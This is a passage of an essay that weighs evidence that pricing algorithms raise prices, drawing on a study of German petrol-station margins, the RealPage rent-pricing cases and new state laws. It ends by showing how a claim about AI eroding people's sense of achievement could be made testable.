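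People can also interfere with the software. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm had learned to punish undercutting, but the experiment produced only limited evidence of collusion, partly because people overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices.

### What would have counted against the claim

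Simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that it has worked in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations, for which pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to trade publications. They had price data from 16,027 stations for January 2016 to December 2018, and used wholesale prices to calculate each station's margin.

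A rival explanation is that the software simply predicts costs and demand better. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Station with no local rival | One of two rivals adopts | Both rivals adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software weakens competition. | Margins stay the same. | Margins change little. | Margins rise. |
| The software predicts costs and demand better. | Margins rise. | The average margin rises. | The average margin rises about twice as much as with one adopter. |

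The evidence would therefore have counted against the claim if margins had been the same whether one or both of two rivals had adopted pricing algorithms. It would also have counted against the claim if margins had risen just as much at stations with no rival nearby, since those stations had no competition to weaken.

No public record shows which stations bought software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They looked for stations that began to change prices more often, to change them by different amounts or to respond faster to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. They identified 3,323 adopters, and more than half of the changes came in the spring and summer of 2017, when the software was spreading.

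Stations that adopted the software might have had better managers or faced different local conditions. The researchers dealt with this by using the share of each brand's other stations that had adopted it. A head office may subsidise the software, which makes its stations more likely to buy it, but presumably does not base that decision on one station's circumstances.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode area saw no significant change in average margins. In areas with two stations, margins did not change significantly if only one adopted a pricing algorithm, but they rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, if both did. Average prices rose by 4 cents a litre, so filling a 50-litre tank cost about 2 euros more.

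Several other findings support the claim:

- Margins rose slowly, and most of the increase came more than a year after both stations had adopted. Software that had simply failed to compete should have produced high margins at once, then lower ones as it improved.
- Stations whose rivals had adopted alone saw no significant change, so the flat average did not hide one station's gain and another's loss.
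- Where both had adopted, the probability that a station would match a rival's price cut within five minutes rose by about 18 percentage points. Its readiness to follow price increases did not rise.
- Leaving out Shell stations, which had a price-matching scheme, did not change the main results.

The estimate for two adopters is imprecise because it rests on only about 100 areas. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66 per cent. The main pattern held in later versions of the study. In a summary titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report a rise of almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted. In the final paper, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find that margins in these markets rose only if every station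 adopted.

The largest remaining doubt is whether the researchers identified the right stations. One software company, a2i, told them it had never operated in Germany, although a trade magazine had listed its product as available there. Some other change in pricing may have produced the same signs, but it would also have to explain why margins rose only where every rival changed. The study also cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated their prices, which would be a different harm from separate programs learning to avoid competition.

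### A harm that either owner could prevent

If margins rise only when both stations adopt, either owner could keep prices down in that town by refusing the software. By the strict definition in *Risk Areas*, the harm in one town is therefore not structural. But no owner could keep prices down across Germany, and no owner would earn more by trying. As with self-driving cars, the case for calling the risk structural is strongest for the whole market.

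The number of affected markets can also grow faster than adoption. Suppose stations adopt the software independently. If 30 per cent of stations have it, every station will have it in 9 per cent of two-station markets and about 3 per cent of three-station markets. If 90 per cent have it, the figures are 81 and 73 per cent. A regulator who found little harm in the early years could not assume that harm would stay low.

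The claim otherwise does well on the tests for ordinary social change. The stations that didn't adopt pricing algorithms provide a baseline, and drivers who pay more for the same petrol are worse off by their own standards. But higher margins don't weaken anyone's ability to vote for new rules, so nothing in the German evidence suggests that the harm is permanent.

### RealPage and the question of fault

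The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements with the renters, according to an October 2026 filing.

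The settlements do not establish who was right. The companies deny wrongdoing and settled to avoid the risk and cost of further litigation, according to the official case website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. They also agreed to change their business practices. Governments have brought their own cases. LivCor, a landlord owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict RealPage's use of landlords' private data.

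The RealPage case differs from the German one because the renters alleged a conspiracy. If they were right, the harm came from misconduct that competition law already forbids. The structural claim is about sellers who adopt software separately. Clark and Ershov point out that this would not break competition law in most countries, because authorities look for communication between competitors. A RealPage settlement therefore cannot show whether the structural claim is true, and a court ruling for RealPage would not have done so either.

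The case also lacks a baseline like the German study's. Joseph Mason, a fellow at the Wharton business school, argues in *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution* (2026) that a shortage of homes, not software, causes high housing costs. A shortage could explain high rents across a city. But if researchers found that rents rose more where all the large landlords used the software than in similar places where only some did, a shortage would explain that difference less well.

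Someone can still be at fault without a conspiracy. Some suppliers have advertised that their software avoids price wars, so a seller who buys it for that purpose knows that customers may pay more. A seller who only wants to save time may be blameless at first, but less so after noticing that margins have risen and rivals have stopped undercutting. The developer is usually better placed to discover this effect, because it can run the software against copies of itself before selling it. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," in remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues.

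### What the new laws cover

American states have started to regulate the software directly. New York passed a law in October 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners, and RealPage challenged it in court the following month. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers any industry but applies only when two or more sellers use a common pricing algorithm and there is an agreement or coercion. Hussein (2026), in *2026 State Legislative Trends in the Northeast*, lists bans on algorithmic rent-setting among the year's trends.

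Local governments are still deciding what to do. In November 2026 the Los Angeles City Council asked its housing staff to recommend rules, according to *LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology* (2026). The motion called for transparency requirements and registration programmes. New York's city council has voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. This ban addresses a different harm, since two sellers who each charge every customer the same high price would not break such a ban.

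Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue that fragmented, vague legislation leaves companies unsure how to avoid penalties. Their complaint about unclear definitions is reasonable, but the German result suggests that narrow laws also leave a gap. New York's rent law does not apply to petrol stations, and California's law would not cover two stations that each used their own software and had no agreement.

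A rule for that gap could require developers to test their software against copies of itself and against common competing products, then report how far prices ended above the competitive level. It could also require sellers to register which pricing software they use, so that a competition authority could repeat the German comparison without guessing which sellers had adopted such software. Clark and Ershov recommend a similar census of petrol-pricing software and suggest that authorities test algorithms in simulated markets.

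The test would have to cover the settings that sellers use, since Bichler and colleagues found that settings can change the outcome. The authority should choose the opponents, because a supplier could pass by picking easy ones. If the register showed that margins had risen only where every seller used the software, the authority could investigate those markets first. A regulator could do all of this without deciding whether the software "intended" to collude.

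### What petrol prices cannot show about society

The claim about pricing software did well partly because petrol is unusually easy to study. Germany has thousands of local markets, stations publish their prices, and researchers can estimate what the stations paid for the fuel. Some areas had no stations that adopted the software, some had one and some had two. A claim about a whole society allows far fewer comparisons, because every industry and public institution may change at about the same time.

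Even within the German sample, the overall effect was small. Both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station areas. If margins rose by 3.2 cents there and nowhere else, the average rise across all these areas was about a quarter of a cent. The finding does not show that software had raised prices noticeably across the German economy. Markets where buyers can't compare prices or sellers offer very different products may also behave differently.

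The evidence supports one premise of the broader arguments, that separate owners who adopt AI for ordinary business reasons can leave other people worse off. This is a serious counterexample to the view that harm requires malice or a malfunction. But it is only one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and evidence that drivers pay 2 euros more for petrol does not show that people will lose their votes or jobs.

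### The same questions about a sense of achievement

Suppose someone claims that AI is undermining people's sense of achievement. This could be a specific threat, and it matters to many people, but it leaves open the question about mechanism. An assistant may do the difficult part of a task, leaving its user with less to be proud of. People may lose heart because a machine does the same work better. Or employers may expect more output once AI is available, leaving no time for careful work. Different forces would counteract each version. Chess players, for example, still take pride in winning although computers can beat the best of them, which counts against the second version, at least for games.

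Without a mechanism, the later questions have no clear answers. Pride in work may have been falling before AI arrived, and the vague claim gives no date or group to compare. Danish workers who used chatbots reported greater job satisfaction, but someone who believes the claim could reply that these workers had forgotten what real achievement felt like. That reply would be an immunising move unless the believer had said beforehand how to check for such forgetting. It is also unclear whether the developer, the employer or the person who chose to use the assistant should answer for the harm.

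The claimant can repair this by starting with one group and one mechanism. The new claim might be that programmers whose employer requires them to use an AI assistant will take less pride in their finished work, because the assistant does the parts they find challenging. Suppose a company with 400 programmers randomly selects half of them to use the assistant for a year while the others wait, and all 400 rate their pride in their work from 0 to 10 every month. If the average falls from 7.0 to 6.4 in the group with the assistant and from 7.0 to 6.8 in the other group, 0.4 points of the first group's fall may be an effect of the assistant. If the average falls equally in both groups, that would count against the claim.

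To test the mechanism, the company could let half of the assistant's users, again chosen at random, do their hardest tasks without it. If pride recovered only in that group, losing the challenging parts of the work would explain the drop better than general discouragement, because both groups would know how capable the assistant was. Ratings could still mislead if people came to expect less of themselves, so the researchers should also ask each person what they had found difficult and how they had solved it.

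This experiment would show whether the assistant reduces pride, but not whether the cause is structural. To test that, researchers could privately ask programmers whether they would do some work unaided if their colleagues did too, and whether they would do so if their colleagues did not. If most said yes to the first question and no to the second, fear of falling behind would be part of the problem. The employer would then be responsible for the working conditions it had set, and could reserve some projects for the whole team to do unaided. If it refused because customers would leave for faster competitors, it would have to show how many would leave, just as the AI company that skipped its safety tests would have to.
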